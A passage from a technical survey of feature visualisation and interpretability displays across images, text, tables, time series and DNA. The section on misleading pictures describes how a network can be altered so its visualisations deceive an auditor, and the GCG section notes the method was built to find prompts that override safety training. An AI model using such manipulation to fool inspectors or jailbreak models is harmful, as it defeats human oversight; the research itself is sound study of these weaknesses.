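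In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with generated reference images and 92% with photographs. They were close to chance without any reference images. They also answered more confidently with photographs than with generated images, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

In a second experiment, 23 people scored 72% with generated pictures and 91% with photographs in the same arrangement. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, as in many published displays, the scores fell to about 65% and 73%. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than novices, so unfamiliarity with the technology doesn't explain the low scores for generated pictures. An unlucky choice of units doesn't explain them either, since units the researchers had picked for their clear pictures gave only slightly better results than random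 ones.

The test could favour photographs, because the images participants have to judge are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues consider this the right test because users mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. They accept that it covers only one use of the pictures, and that less extreme test images would probably lower both scores.

People can guess which photograph activates a unit without knowing why it does. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim that generated pictures isolate what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had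 to pick the copy that activated the unit more. If a generated picture reveals that a unit detects a dog's eyes rather than its whole face, it should help people choose correctly.

The study involved 323 online workers, with 50 in each main condition. Participants who saw generated pictures were right about 67% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw no reference images. Accuracy was also 66% or 67% for participants who saw photographs, photographs blurred except for the important patch, or a mixture of five photographs and four generated pictures. The mixture did no better than either kind of image alone, which counts against the idea that the two make up for each other's weaknesses.

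Simple rules did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was correct 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied area. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points above the online workers. The task may therefore have been unable to show much difference between kinds of image. The squares also had a fixed size and could cover several features at once. Even so, the experiment did not support the idea that generated pictures are especially good at revealing causes.

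#### Larger models are not easier to interpret

These results might have been specific to GoogLeNet, a small network from 2014. Larger networks have more units, so they might be less likely to store several features in each one. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with nine models. The smallest, GoogLeNet, had 6.8 million weights, and the largest, ConvNeXt-B, had 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people did a task similar to the one Borowski and colleagues had used, giving over 130,000 responses about 767 units.

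With photographs as reference images, people scored around 80% for every model. Model size and the amount of training data made no practical difference, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Generated pictures helped less than photographs for every model. They helped more for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, as one would expect if such examples and the noise in the pictures have a common cause, but photographs were still far better.

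Scores of 80% depended on extreme test images. For two of the models, the researchers replaced the test images that activated a unit most strongly with ones from around the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more than 99 out of 100 photographs do. Scores dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with generated pictures. This matters more for a visual tool than the comparison between models does, because a user who looks up a unit while examining an ordinary photograph will usually be dealing with activations at this level or below, where neither kind of reference image is a reliable guide.

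Polysemantic units may cause part of the difficulty. The researchers estimate that testing whether people can interpret each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) offers an automatic check, a score that is high when the images that activate a unit resemble each other. For example, the 16 dataset images that most strongly activate one of the top-scoring units all contain a close-up of a koala. The score agreed well with online workers' judgements of similarity in a study with 1,000 questions. A tool could use the score to warn people about polysemantic units, though it measures how alike the examples are, not how well a person can predict the next activation.

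### Networks with misleading pictures

All these experiments assume that nobody has altered the network to make its pictures misleading. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make its pictures display almost anything while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

Their first method exploits the fact that a picture on its way from noise to a finished visualisation never looks like a photograph. Suppose GoogLeNet has a unit *F* for feathers and a unit *D* for doughnuts, and the manipulator wants a feather detector whose picture is a doughnut. The manipulator adds a small classifier *E*, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for generated images, and three more units:

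- *B* = *D* − *kE*, or 0 if that is negative
- *C* = *F* − *k*(1 − *E*), or 0 if that is negative
- *A* = *B* + *C*

The constant *k* is larger than any activation of *D* or *F*. With *k* = 100, some made-up activations give these results:

| Input | *D* | *F* | *E* | *B* | *C* | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
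| Generated image with traces of a feather | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generated image with traces of a doughnut | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

For photographs, *A* behaves exactly like the feather detector. During activation maximisation, only doughnuts raise it, so the resulting picture is a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer, and in one version the pictures showed the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier occasionally made mistakes.

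Their second method needs no classifier. Generated pictures activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, so the method adds components that stay at zero until an activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. In another network, ResNet-50, this made the generated pictures for all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

An inspector who examined the design of these networks would notice the additional parts. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) avoids adding parts by retraining the existing weights to change the picture while preserving the internal representations. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) presents an attack that changes a unit's generated pictures and its dataset examples at the same time. A company could use such methods to hide something from a regulator, so agreement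 between the two kinds of image is weak evidence when the auditor has no reason to trust the model's supplier.

#### Networks that nobody has altered

A similar separation between photographs and generated pictures exists in the ordinary GoogLeNet, which is more relevant to most users because they don't face a saboteur. Geirhos and colleagues generated pictures for the labels in the last layer, where the correct meaning of each unit is known. They then compared the activations from these pictures with those from photographs in every earlier layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs with the same label, such as two cats, and 0 is the similarity between photographs with different labels, such as a cat and an aeroplane.

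The generated pictures scored about 0 through the first two-thirds of the network. In those layers, the picture for "cat" had no more in common with photographs of cats than with photographs of aeroplanes. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network can therefore give the right answer for a picture while processing it in an unusual way, and such a picture is a poor guide to how the network recognises real cats. The result covers one method and the last layer of one network, but anyone who proposes a new method can repeat the check.

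Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a user could infer from perfect pictures. Suppose a user knows which image activates a unit most, which activates it least, and that the activations are 10 and 0. If the user guesses 5 for any other image, the guess will be wrong by at most 5. They prove that no way of interpreting the two pictures can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. For any unit, there could be another with the same two extremes that responds very differently to other images. For example, the same picture of a dog might activate both units at 10, while most other pictures of dogs activate one at 9 and the other at 1.

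The proof concerns guarantees in the worst case. Units in trained networks may be more predictable than the worst case, and the 82% in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues indicates that people learn something from the pictures. The argument would also apply to a tool that displayed only the strongest and weakest dataset examples, which is a good reason to display the middle of the range as well. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using generated pictures to form hypotheses, testing those hypotheses by other means, and always adding dataset examples.

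### Better pictures and current models

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who defended the technique, had described it as a building block to combine with other tools. Fel and colleagues add that the results might be poor because the pictures are too unrealistic and people use them in isolation. When they applied the 2017 method to a vision transformer, the pictures contained far more fine detail than photographs do, a problem they did not see in older networks.

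Their method, MACO, makes this impossible. Each wave pattern in a Fourier transform has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. MACO sets every magnitude to the average for real photographs and adjusts only the phases:

image = inverse Fourier transform of *r* × *e*^(*iφ*), with *r* fixed and *φ* free to change

The magnitudes are fixed because people in psychological experiments were more sensitive to changes in phase than in magnitude. The fixed magnitudes replace the penalty, so there is no λ to set, and the program needs only random crops and added noise to keep the pictures stable.

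Fel and colleagues tested MACO on 174 people with a version of the covered-square task and three networks. Participants who saw MACO's pictures did significantly better than those who saw pictures from the 2017 method, who did not do significantly better than participants who saw no pictures. The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict. All the units came from the output layer and no group saw dataset examples, so the study shows progress over the older pictures but doesn't address Borowski and colleagues' findings.

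Greater realism also has drawbacks. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and the noise, the activation more than doubled, but the pictures became less realistic. They acknowledge that a realistic picture may explain nothing, and that a network may rely on an unnatural pattern that MACO cannot draw. Other systems have since incorporated MACO. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), for example, uses it to create one picture for all the units that contributed to a prediction.

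*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real photographs instead of maximising a unit's activation. It collects photographs that represent a label or activate a unit, records how the activations in several layers are distributed, and generates an image with similar distributions. Suppose a channel has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 5 at four positions in a photograph. A generated image full of repeated ears might have 5 at all four. The method sorts both lists and penalises the differences, so the repeated ears incur a large penalty, while a single ear in a different place incurs none. For units inside the network, it also weights each activation by its relevance to the target, to keep grass out of a beak detector's picture even if many of the photographed birds are standing on it.

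The resulting pictures are much easier to recognise. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified the correct label for 67% of the pictures from ResNet-50, compared with 13% for MACO and 69% for real photographs. For a large vision transformer, the figures were 68%, 4% and 65%. In a study, 58 people also rated the new pictures higher, and the descriptions they wrote without knowing the label were closer to it.

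Recognising a label is different from predicting a network's behaviour, however. Görgün and colleagues build their pictures to match photographs of the label or photographs that activate the unit, so some resemblance is expected. One of their tasks asked people how well a unit's picture reflected photographs that strongly activate it, which is a resemblance the method was designed to produce. The picture in effect summarises dataset examples, keeping what the network registers. That could be useful on a crowded screen, but it moves the method towards the realistic end of the spectrum, where the original argument about isolating causes is weakest.

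Other researchers are extending activation maximisation to more kinds of model. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, apply a single framework to the intermediate layers of both convolutional networks and vision transformers. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) adapts the method to latent diffusion models, which create images by removing noise from a compressed representation over many steps. Researchers can already strengthen a feature in such a model and see how the generated image changes, but this does not show what activates the feature.

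*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) extends human experiments to current general-purpose vision models, including DINOv3. Participants see a generated picture of a feature, photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where it occurs in those photographs. In one task they click where they expect to find the feature in a new photograph, and in another they describe the feature. These tasks are closer to how people use a real tool than choosing between two extreme images is. Because participants see all three displays together, the tasks measure how understandable a feature is but cannot isolate the generated picture's contribution.

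The newer methods therefore produce recognisable pictures from modern networks, but the objection that photographs are more useful remains open. Settling it would require giving one group of people the improved pictures and another group dataset examples, then asking both to predict moderate activations in a current model.

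## Why data without pictorial structure is harder

Three properties of photographs make image networks comparatively easy to illustrate: a pixel can become slightly brighter, neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, and people recognise what a photograph shows at a glance. Most other data lack at least one of these properties, and each missing property causes a different problem for a visual tool.

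| Data | Can an input change gradually? | Do neighbouring values belong together? | How does a person take in an example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | yes | yes | at a glance |
| Text | no | yes, but distant words matter too | by reading |
| Table of records | numbers yes, categories no | no, the order of columns is arbitrary | by comparing values |
| Time series | yes | yes | the shape at a glance, its meaning with expertise |
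| Graph of nodes and links | no, a link exists or it does not | yes, but a drawing can put nodes anywhere | at a glance if it is small |
| Sound | yes | yes | by listening |
| DNA | no, there are only four letters | yes, but distant stretches matter too | from a specialist's diagram |

### Words have nothing between them

Activation maximisation changes an input in tiny steps. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that a pixel can fade from green to red, but no series of words leads gradually from "green" to "red".

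A language model does turn each token into a vector of continuous numbers, so a program can adjust the vector instead. The result, however, will usually belong to no token at all. Suppose a unit calculates

activation = *w* · *e* − 1.2, or 0 if that is negative

where *e* is the vector of a word, *w* is (1, 1), and the dot means multiplying matching components and adding up the products. The vocabulary has three words.

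| Vector | *w* · *e* | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Word A: (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Word B: (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Word C: (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Best vector of length 1: (0.707, 0.707) | 1.414 | 0.21 |

The optimisation finds an input that activates the unit, but that input lies halfway between A and B, where there is no word. Rounding to the nearest word gives A or B. A tool that displayed either one would wrongly suggest that the unit detects it, when no word in the vocabulary activates the unit. Starting from a real word doesn't help either, because the activation is flat at zero there and the gradient gives no direction to follow.

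Bäuerle and Wexler tried to get around the problem in BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. Their program fed the model a weighted mixture of tokens and gradually forced the mixture to settle on one. It calculated the weights with the softmax function:

weight of a token = *e*^(score / *T*), divided by the sum of that quantity over all tokens

Here *e* is the constant 2.718, and *T* is the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 52% and 48% at a temperature of 10, 73% and 27% at 1, and 99.995% and 0.005% at 0.1. The program adjusts the scores by following the gradient and lowers the temperature as it goes.

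Every run started from one of the ten sentences in a large collection that activated the unit most, so the program only had to improve on a good input. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence became gibberish. In many other runs, the program could not even get back to its starting activation. Changing a single word worked more often than changing a whole sentence, but was still unreliable.

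Bäuerle and Wexler built displays of the process to find out why it failed. In one sentence, "hands" activated the unit more than any other word, but it had a low weight early on, and the program dropped it as the temperature fell. That left three word fragments, none of which activated the unit strongly. In another case, "for" activated the unit most, but the words with the most similar vectors barely activated it, so the program could not move towards "for" by gradual improvement.

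Reconstructing a sentence from the activations of a whole layer worked better than optimizing text for a single unit. The researchers recorded a layer's activations for one sentence, then started from random words and searched for a sentence that reproduced those activations. They recovered much of the original from early layers. From some layers, "duties" came back as "interests" and "sites" as "venues", which suggests that those layers preserved the meaning better than the exact word. Reconstruction may have been easier because the search had many numbers to match instead of one. The results still varied unpredictably between runs.

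### Searching among real sentences

Later methods try only real tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 10 positions to fill, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, possible sequences. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 3 × 10^30 years to try them all.

Activation maximisation works on images because the gradient accurately predicts the effect of a small change. Swapping one word for another is a large change, so the prediction may be badly wrong. The number of possible inputs alone cannot explain the difficulty, because images have a vast number too. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each value, that number has more than 362,000 digits.

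Suppose words lie along a line at 0, 1 and 5, and a unit's activation at point *x* is 5 − (*x* − 2)², or 0 if that is negative. At the word at 0, the activation is 1 and the gradient is 4, so the gradient predicts a gain of 4 from moving to the word at 1 and a gain of 20 from moving to the word at 5. The true activation is 4 at the word at 1 and 0 at the word at 5, so the swap with the largest predicted gain switches the unit off.

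Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist:

1. Start with a sequence of tokens.
2. Use the gradient to estimate, for each position and each token in the vocabulary, how much a swap would raise the activation.
3. Draw some swaps at random from the most promising ones and run the model on each.
4. Keep the best sequence and repeat.

Researchers devised the method to find prompts that override a language model's safety training. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted it to units and directions inside Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion weights. Left to itself, GCG tends to produce gibberish, so they added a penalty for unnatural text:

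score = activation − λ × cross-entropy

The cross-entropy measures how badly a language model predicts each token of the text from the ones before it, and λ is the weight of the penalty, as it was for images. Suppose a gibberish prompt has an activation of 8 and a cross-entropy of 7, and a more natural one has 6 and 4. The gibberish scores higher with λ = 0.5, by 4.5 to 4, but the natural prompt scores higher with λ = 1, by 2 to 1. Nobody knows in advance which λ will produce the most informative text, so the program works with eight values at once and shows the user the results for all of them.

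The program first searched for text that Pythia would continue with "dog", with the word itself banned. One fairly natural result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", after which "dog" was narrowly the most likely next token. A result that began "canine reading Bh triv" gave "dog" a much larger lead, but by Pythia's own measure this text was about 200 times as surprising per token as the first.

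The generated prompts were informative for one unit in layer 10. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The unit also responded to misspellings such as "exmaple" and to odd combinations such as "ie for example", which a search through ordinary text would rarely find. Many unrelated prompts produced activations below 5. A tool that displayed only the strongest prompts would therefore make the unit seem more specific than it is.

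Other results were less encouraging. Sixty runs on the same unit, each from a different random start, reached maximum activations between 2.4 and 10.2, so a user who ran the program once could easily miss the pattern. A unit in layer 3 responded to words such as "modules", to numbered list items and to the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues could not work out what it did, although their prompts activated it more than any passage they had found in a large collection of text.

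They also compared their method with a search through 100 million tokens of existing text, using random directions in the residual stream. The generated prompts reached higher values overall, but existing passages did slightly better when the prompts had to be about as natural as real text. So generated text is most useful for studying unusual inputs, and a user loses little by looking at real passages for typical ones.

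#### Newer search methods

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how reliable the gradient's shortlist is in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Swaps that raised the activation were hardly more common near the top of the shortlist than further down, although those near the top produced a disproportionate share of the large gains. The gradient also undervalued many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

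The ADAPT method first grows short texts without using gradients. It adds tokens to which the model assigns high probability, some in the middle and some at the end, and keeps the texts that activate the feature most. Adding tokens in the middle helps when a feature responds to a single word. If the program measures activation at the last token and can only add to the end, it will tend to repeat that word, even though a different earlier context might activate the feature more. ADAPT then improves the texts by swapping tokens, choosing some swaps with the gradient and others from the model's predictions. It keeps three groups of texts separate so that they do not all become versions of the same sentence.

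In a test on 486 features from sparse autoencoders, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% of the features and a higher activation than the method of Thompson and colleagues for 78.6%. A run for one feature takes about 80 seconds on one graphics processor, so covering the roughly 16,000 features of a single layer would take about 15 days, whereas one pass through a collection of text yields examples for all of them. ADAPT makes more sense for a few features that a user wants to examine closely, or for combinations of features. When it had to activate a feature for Marvel films and one for magnets together, it produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet".

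Cardoso and colleagues, who disagree with Thompson and colleagues about natural text, found that penalizing unnatural text in GCG lowered the activations and did not make the prompts easier to interpret. Three raters scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched real examples). Prompts with higher activations tended to score better, even without a penalty, and ADAPT's prompts scored significantly better than GCG's.

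However, the raters first read an explanation of each feature, which the researchers had written because some features are hard to infer from examples. The ratings therefore measure whether a person can find a known pattern in a prompt, not whether they can discover the pattern themselves. A user who opens a tool to learn what a feature means doesn't have that explanation.

*ContextBench* (2025), a set of tests for such methods, keeps natural text as a goal. One method it proposes keeps the tokens that activate a feature most and has a second language model rewrite the rest. As with image generators in feature visualisation, some of the resulting text may reflect only what the second model tends to write.

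### Passages take time to read

If a tool displays ten text features, each with ten 30-word passages, the user has 3,000 words to read, which takes more than 12 minutes at 240 words a minute. A hundred small photographs fit on one screen, and a user can spot floppy ears among them in seconds. A short label for each text feature would be faster to read but less precise.

Colour can at least show the reader which words matter. Thompson and colleagues tested 32 replacements for every token in a prompt. The colour of a token shows how far a unit's activation falls with the replacement that lowers it most, and a bar above the token shows how far it falls with the replacement that lowers it least. If a unit has an activation of 8, and the replacements for one token leave it between 1 and 7, the colour shows a drop of 7 and the bar a drop of 1. The strong colour means the token matters, and the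 short bar means a similar token would activate the unit almost as strongly. A tall bar would mean the unit depends on that exact token.

Such tests rely on the finite vocabulary that otherwise makes text difficult. A program can try every token at a given position, as Bäuerle and Wexler did to establish that "hands" was the best choice in their sentence. This is impossible for an ear in a photograph, because there is no complete list of things that could replace it.

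### Features that no single example shows

Some features of a language model concern the structure of a text or what is likely to come next, and reading a passage that activates such a feature may not reveal what it stands for. For example, a feature that is active on the prompt "36+59=" might stand for a first number of 36, a sum of 95, a sum that ends in 5, or final digits of 6 and 9. More examples don't necessarily resolve the ambiguity, since "16+79=" and "56+39=" both fit the last three descriptions.

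Anthropic's researchers solved this for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku by plotting feature activations on a grid instead of displaying text. They extracted the features with a second network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, and ran the model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. In a feature's operand plot, one axis is the first number, the other is the second, and the colour of each cell shows the activation. The table lists some idealised patterns, all of which include 36 + 59.

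| Pattern in the plot | What activates the feature | Coloured cells |
|---|---|---|
| One straight stripe parallel to an axis | the first number is 36 | 100 |
| One thin diagonal line | the sum is 95 | 96 |
| One broad diagonal band | the sum is between 88 and 96 | 837 |
| Parallel diagonal lines | the sum ends in 5 | 1,000 |
| A regular grid of dots | the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 | 100 |

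A user can quickly tell these apart, even though the features are abstract. The plot also covers every addition of this kind, whereas a set of photographs or a list of passages cannot be complete.

The patterns also reveal something about how the network adds. A feature that reads both numbers directly receives one contribution from each and replaces a negative sum with zero:

activation = *p*(first number) + *q*(second number), or 0 if that is negative

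Any constant can be included in *p*. Suppose such a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so that *p*(1) + *q*(4) and *p*(2) + *q*(3) are both positive. Their total equals that of *p*(1) + *q*(3) and *p*(2) + *q*(4), so at least one of those must be positive too. The feature is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, and cannot represent a sum of exactly 5. In the plot, if two opposite corners of a rectangle are coloured, at least one of the other two is also coloured.

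A grid of dots fits this rule, but a thin diagonal line doesn't. A network with a feature for one exact sum must therefore have calculated something else first. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features with grids perform that earlier calculation, as interventions on them largely confirmed.

An operand plot shows how a feature responds to just one form of prompt. The same feature may also respond to dates or page numbers, which the plot doesn't show. A tool can draw such a plot only if somebody already suspects that the feature is related to addition, so users still need to look at ordinary examples first.

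### Tables and graphs

A stripe in an operand plot has a meaning because 36 lies between 35 and 37. The order of pixels in a photograph matters too, since shuffling them would make the subject unrecognisable. The columns of a data table have no such order. A bank's records might list age, income, postcode and debts, but debts could just as well come first. Ten columns can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, and rearranging them changes the shape of a heatmap over the columns but not its meaning. Any shape that catches the user's eye is therefore an accident of the layout.

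Activation maximisation is also harder to use on this kind of data. A unit in a network that assesses loans might calculate 2 × debts − income. To maximise that value, the program would keep raising the debts and push the income below zero, because money has no fixed minimum or maximum, as pixels do with pure black and pure white. A designer can set limits for each column, but the program may still produce an impossible combination, such as an age of 20 with 30 years of work experience.

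Showing real records avoids this. A tool can display prototypes, which are typical records that stand for a larger group, alongside similar records that don't activate the unit. If two applicants differ only in their debts and produce activations of 0 and 10, the user can see that debt made the difference. Such pairs may be rare in real data.

Another option is to use the operand plot, with one column on each axis. Shapes in the plot have meaning again because the numbers within each column have an order, even if the columns themselves do not. But a table with 20 columns has 190 pairs, each plot depends on the values chosen for the other 18 columns, and no plot can show an effect that requires three columns together.

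Graph networks process nodes and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A bond either exists or does not, but following the gradient produces fractions of bonds, much like the mixtures of words in BERT. A program can instead build a graph step by step and keep the additions that raise the activation, subject to rules such as the maximum of four bonds for a carbon atom. The number of possible graphs grows quickly with the number of nodes. Ten nodes have 45 possible links, which can form about 35 trillion graphs even if all the nodes are the same kind.

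Displaying the result is a separate problem because the same graph can look like a neat ring or a tangle depending on where the nodes are placed. Chemists have conventions for drawing molecules, so they would recognise a ring of six carbon atoms immediately. A graph of bank transfers has no standard layout, so its user would have to trace the links one by one.

### Time series and sound

Like the pixels in a photograph, the values in a heartbeat recording can change gradually and their order matters, so activation maximisation can be applied directly. *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series* (2024) applies it to series with a single variable. The results are harder to judge than generated images. Almost anyone can see that a generated dog has too many eyes, but only a specialist can tell whether a generated heartbeat curve is possible.

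Displays that mark parts of a real recording avoid this problem. *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018) describes the class activation map, which works for networks that average each filter's activations over time just before the output. The map gives each moment *t* the value

map(*t*) = sum over all filters of (weight of the filter for the label × activation of the filter at *t*)

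Suppose one filter detects steep rises and has activations of 0, 4 and 0 at three moments, while another detects flat stretches and has activations of 1, 0 and 1. If their weights for the label "abnormal" are 2 and −1, adding the weighted activations at each moment gives a map of −1, 8 and −1. A tool can colour the curve with these values so the middle stands out. The average of the map, 2, is the label's score, apart from any constant, so the display accounts exactly for the network's answer.

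Like a saliency map, a marked stretch of a heartbeat recording shows where to look but not what the network detected there. A cardiologist may recognise the stretch, but other users need to see it next to prototypes, such as a typical healthy heartbeat and a typical abnormal one.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that each medium needs its own kind of symbol, and it suggests audio clips for sound networks. Some familiar things have no good name, such as the article's example of the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A picture conveys this immediately, and an audio clip could do the same for the particular rattle of a loose car part.

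Twenty audio clips of three seconds each take a minute to play, and a user can't listen to them side by side. A spectrogram, which plots pitch against time and shows loudness as brightness, makes clips easier to skim. But most people can't recognise a voice or an instrument from a spectrogram, so a tool would need both the spectrogram and the audio.

The operand plots suggest revising the rule, because the symbol has to suit what the feature represents, which may differ from the form of the input. Addition problems reach a language model as text, so the rule would call for text as the symbol, but a grid of numbers explains the features far better.

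### DNA has diagrams of its own

DNA combines several of these difficulties. It is written in four letters, A, C, G and T, with no intermediate values, and most people cannot tell what a stretch of it means by looking at it. But biologists had to display patterns in DNA long before they used neural networks, and tool builders can start from their diagrams.

The best known is the sequence logo. As *Identifying DNA Sequence Motifs Using Deep Learning* (2023) explains, one lines up many related sequences and calculates the share *p* of each letter at each position. These shares determine how much information the position carries:

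information = 2 + the sum of *p* × log₂ *p* over the four letters

The logo stacks the letters at each position and makes each letter's height its frequency *p* times the information at that position. If all the sequences have a T there, the information is 2 bits and the logo shows a single T 2 bits tall. If half have an A and half have a G, the information is 1 bit and each letter is half a bit tall. If all four letters are equally common, the information is zero and the position is blank. A biologist can read the pattern almost as quickly as a lay person recognises a dog in a picture.

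Users can also check a network against logos. The network in that paper predicts splice sites, the places where a cell cuts unneeded pieces out of the copy of a gene. The logo for one type of site contains a stretch rich in C and T, which biologists already knew to be important, and a heatmap of the network's attention highlighted the same region.

Sometimes the units can be drawn in this way. A filter in the first layer of a convolutional DNA network has one weight for each letter at each position. *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025) notes in a review of genetics research that this makes the filter equivalent to a scoring table that biologists call a position weight matrix. If a filter gives 2 points for a T in the first position, 2 for a C in the second, and 1 for an A or 0 for a G in the third, the sequence TCA scores 5 and TCG scores 4. A tool can draw these weights directly, without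 optimisation or examples. If a unit can't be read off its weights but covers few letters, it can be tested on every possible sequence. There are only 1,048,576 sequences of 10 letters, compared with about 10^47 sequences of 10 tokens.

*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) warns that first-layer filters do not reliably learn motifs, the short patterns that matter in biology, unless designers build the network to encourage this, for example by making it summarise large stretches of DNA at once. Gradients are noisy for the same reason as with words, since they measure the effect of moving towards DNA letters that are partly A and partly C.

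Logos also don't show which letters occur together. If half of a set of sequences contain AC and the other half GT, the logo shows A and G at the first position and C and T at the second. An even mix of AT and GC would produce the same logo. If a protein binds only to AC and GT, a reader can't tell that from the logo.

#### Showing where a motif has its effect

Many DNA networks predict a whole profile, such as how accessible the DNA is at each position along a stretch. Ordinary contribution scores give each input letter one number for its effect on the whole profile, so opposite effects at different positions can cancel out.

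*Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) presents PISA, a method that calculates a separate score for each pair of input letter and output position. The paper's squid plots show these scores with the DNA along the bottom, the predicted profile along the top, and red or blue lines from each letter to the positions where it raises or lowers the prediction. Its heatmaps show them with input position on one axis and output position on the other.

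Shapes have meaning again in the heatmap, where a vertical stripe marks a motif that affects a long stretch of the profile. For a piece of fruit-fly DNA, three stripes marked the motifs of Zelda, a protein that opens tightly packed DNA. The middle motif influenced about 800 positions.

A diagonal band means that letters affect only their immediate surroundings. In the fruit-fly data, the band was an experimental artifact, because the enzyme used to measure accessibility prefers certain letters. McAnany and colleagues confirmed this by training a network only on closed stretches of DNA, where there is little to learn except the enzyme's preference. Its heatmap showed only the band. After they separated this network's contribution from the full prediction, the remaining part showed only the stripes.

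PISA also revealed how repeats of the letters C and A affect accessibility, which ordinary scores had hidden. They create a small dip with a raised shoulder on each side, so the positive and negative scores cancel out. When the researchers replaced 712 of these repeats in simulations, the dip and shoulders flattened, but the predicted total hardly changed.

The squid plot is easier to read than the heatmap until several motifs overlap and the lines cover each other. Either display is only as good as the network behind it. In a test with yeast, the researchers used a network to design three altered stretches of DNA that should move a nucleosome, a spool of protein that DNA winds around. Two of the three worked as predicted. The plots show which DNA letters matter but not which proteins respond to them.

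PISA connects the input to the output but doesn't show what happens in the hidden layers between them. To study these layers, researchers have begun to train sparse autoencoders on DNA networks, but Nagai and colleagues report that a single feature often captures a fragment of a biological concept or several concepts merged together. Researchers usually interpret such features from indirect evidence, such as overlap with known regions of the genome. Changing the DNA and checking whether the feature responds as expected would be a more direct test.

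### Problem cases for images

Images are easier to display than most of these data, but their advantages are smaller than they look. Pixel values can change gradually, which makes activation maximisation possible but also allows the noise that regularisation has to suppress. Text can't change by imperceptible amounts, which may be why Cardoso and colleagues found most of their highest-scoring prompts interpretable without any penalty. However, they tested sparse autoencoder features, which tend to have clearer meanings than the units in most image experiments.

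Recognising a picture quickly can also give users false confidence, as with the GoogLeNet unit that seemed to detect dogs' heads but responded mostly to fur. Users confused by a passage of text at least know that they have not understood the feature.

Some image features are abstract too. A unit that responds whenever two objects have the same colour would be as hard to recognise from one photograph as a unit that responds to sums ending in 5 would be from one addition. Its dataset examples might show two red cars, two green bottles and two white dogs, and a user would have to compare the examples to find the rule.

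Detectors in both kinds of network also make mistakes. The unit that responds to "exmaple" is similar to image units that fire on an adversarial pattern. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that a detector's label can be useful even if the detector is flawed, and that its mistakes can be interesting. These mistakes are easier to study in text or DNA, where a program can replace one token or letter with every alternative and list the results. For images, a designer has to decide which changes to try, so mistakes that nobody thought of go unnoticed.

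## Plotting hidden representations as maps, grids and lines

A map of hidden representations shows each input as a point, with inputs that have similar representations near each other. If photographs of dogs form one group and photographs of cats another, a user can see that the layer distinguishes the two without knowing what any single unit detects. However, a hidden representation has hundreds of dimensions, so every method of plotting it on a two-dimensional screen loses information. The conclusions a user can draw from the plot depend on what information the method loses.

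### Principal component analysis casts a shadow

Principal component analysis (PCA), mentioned earlier for grouping channels, can also produce a map. Its axes are the direction in which the points spread out most and the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. The table shows the activations of a layer's three units for four inputs, with each unit's average subtracted.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
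|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.24 | 1.41 |
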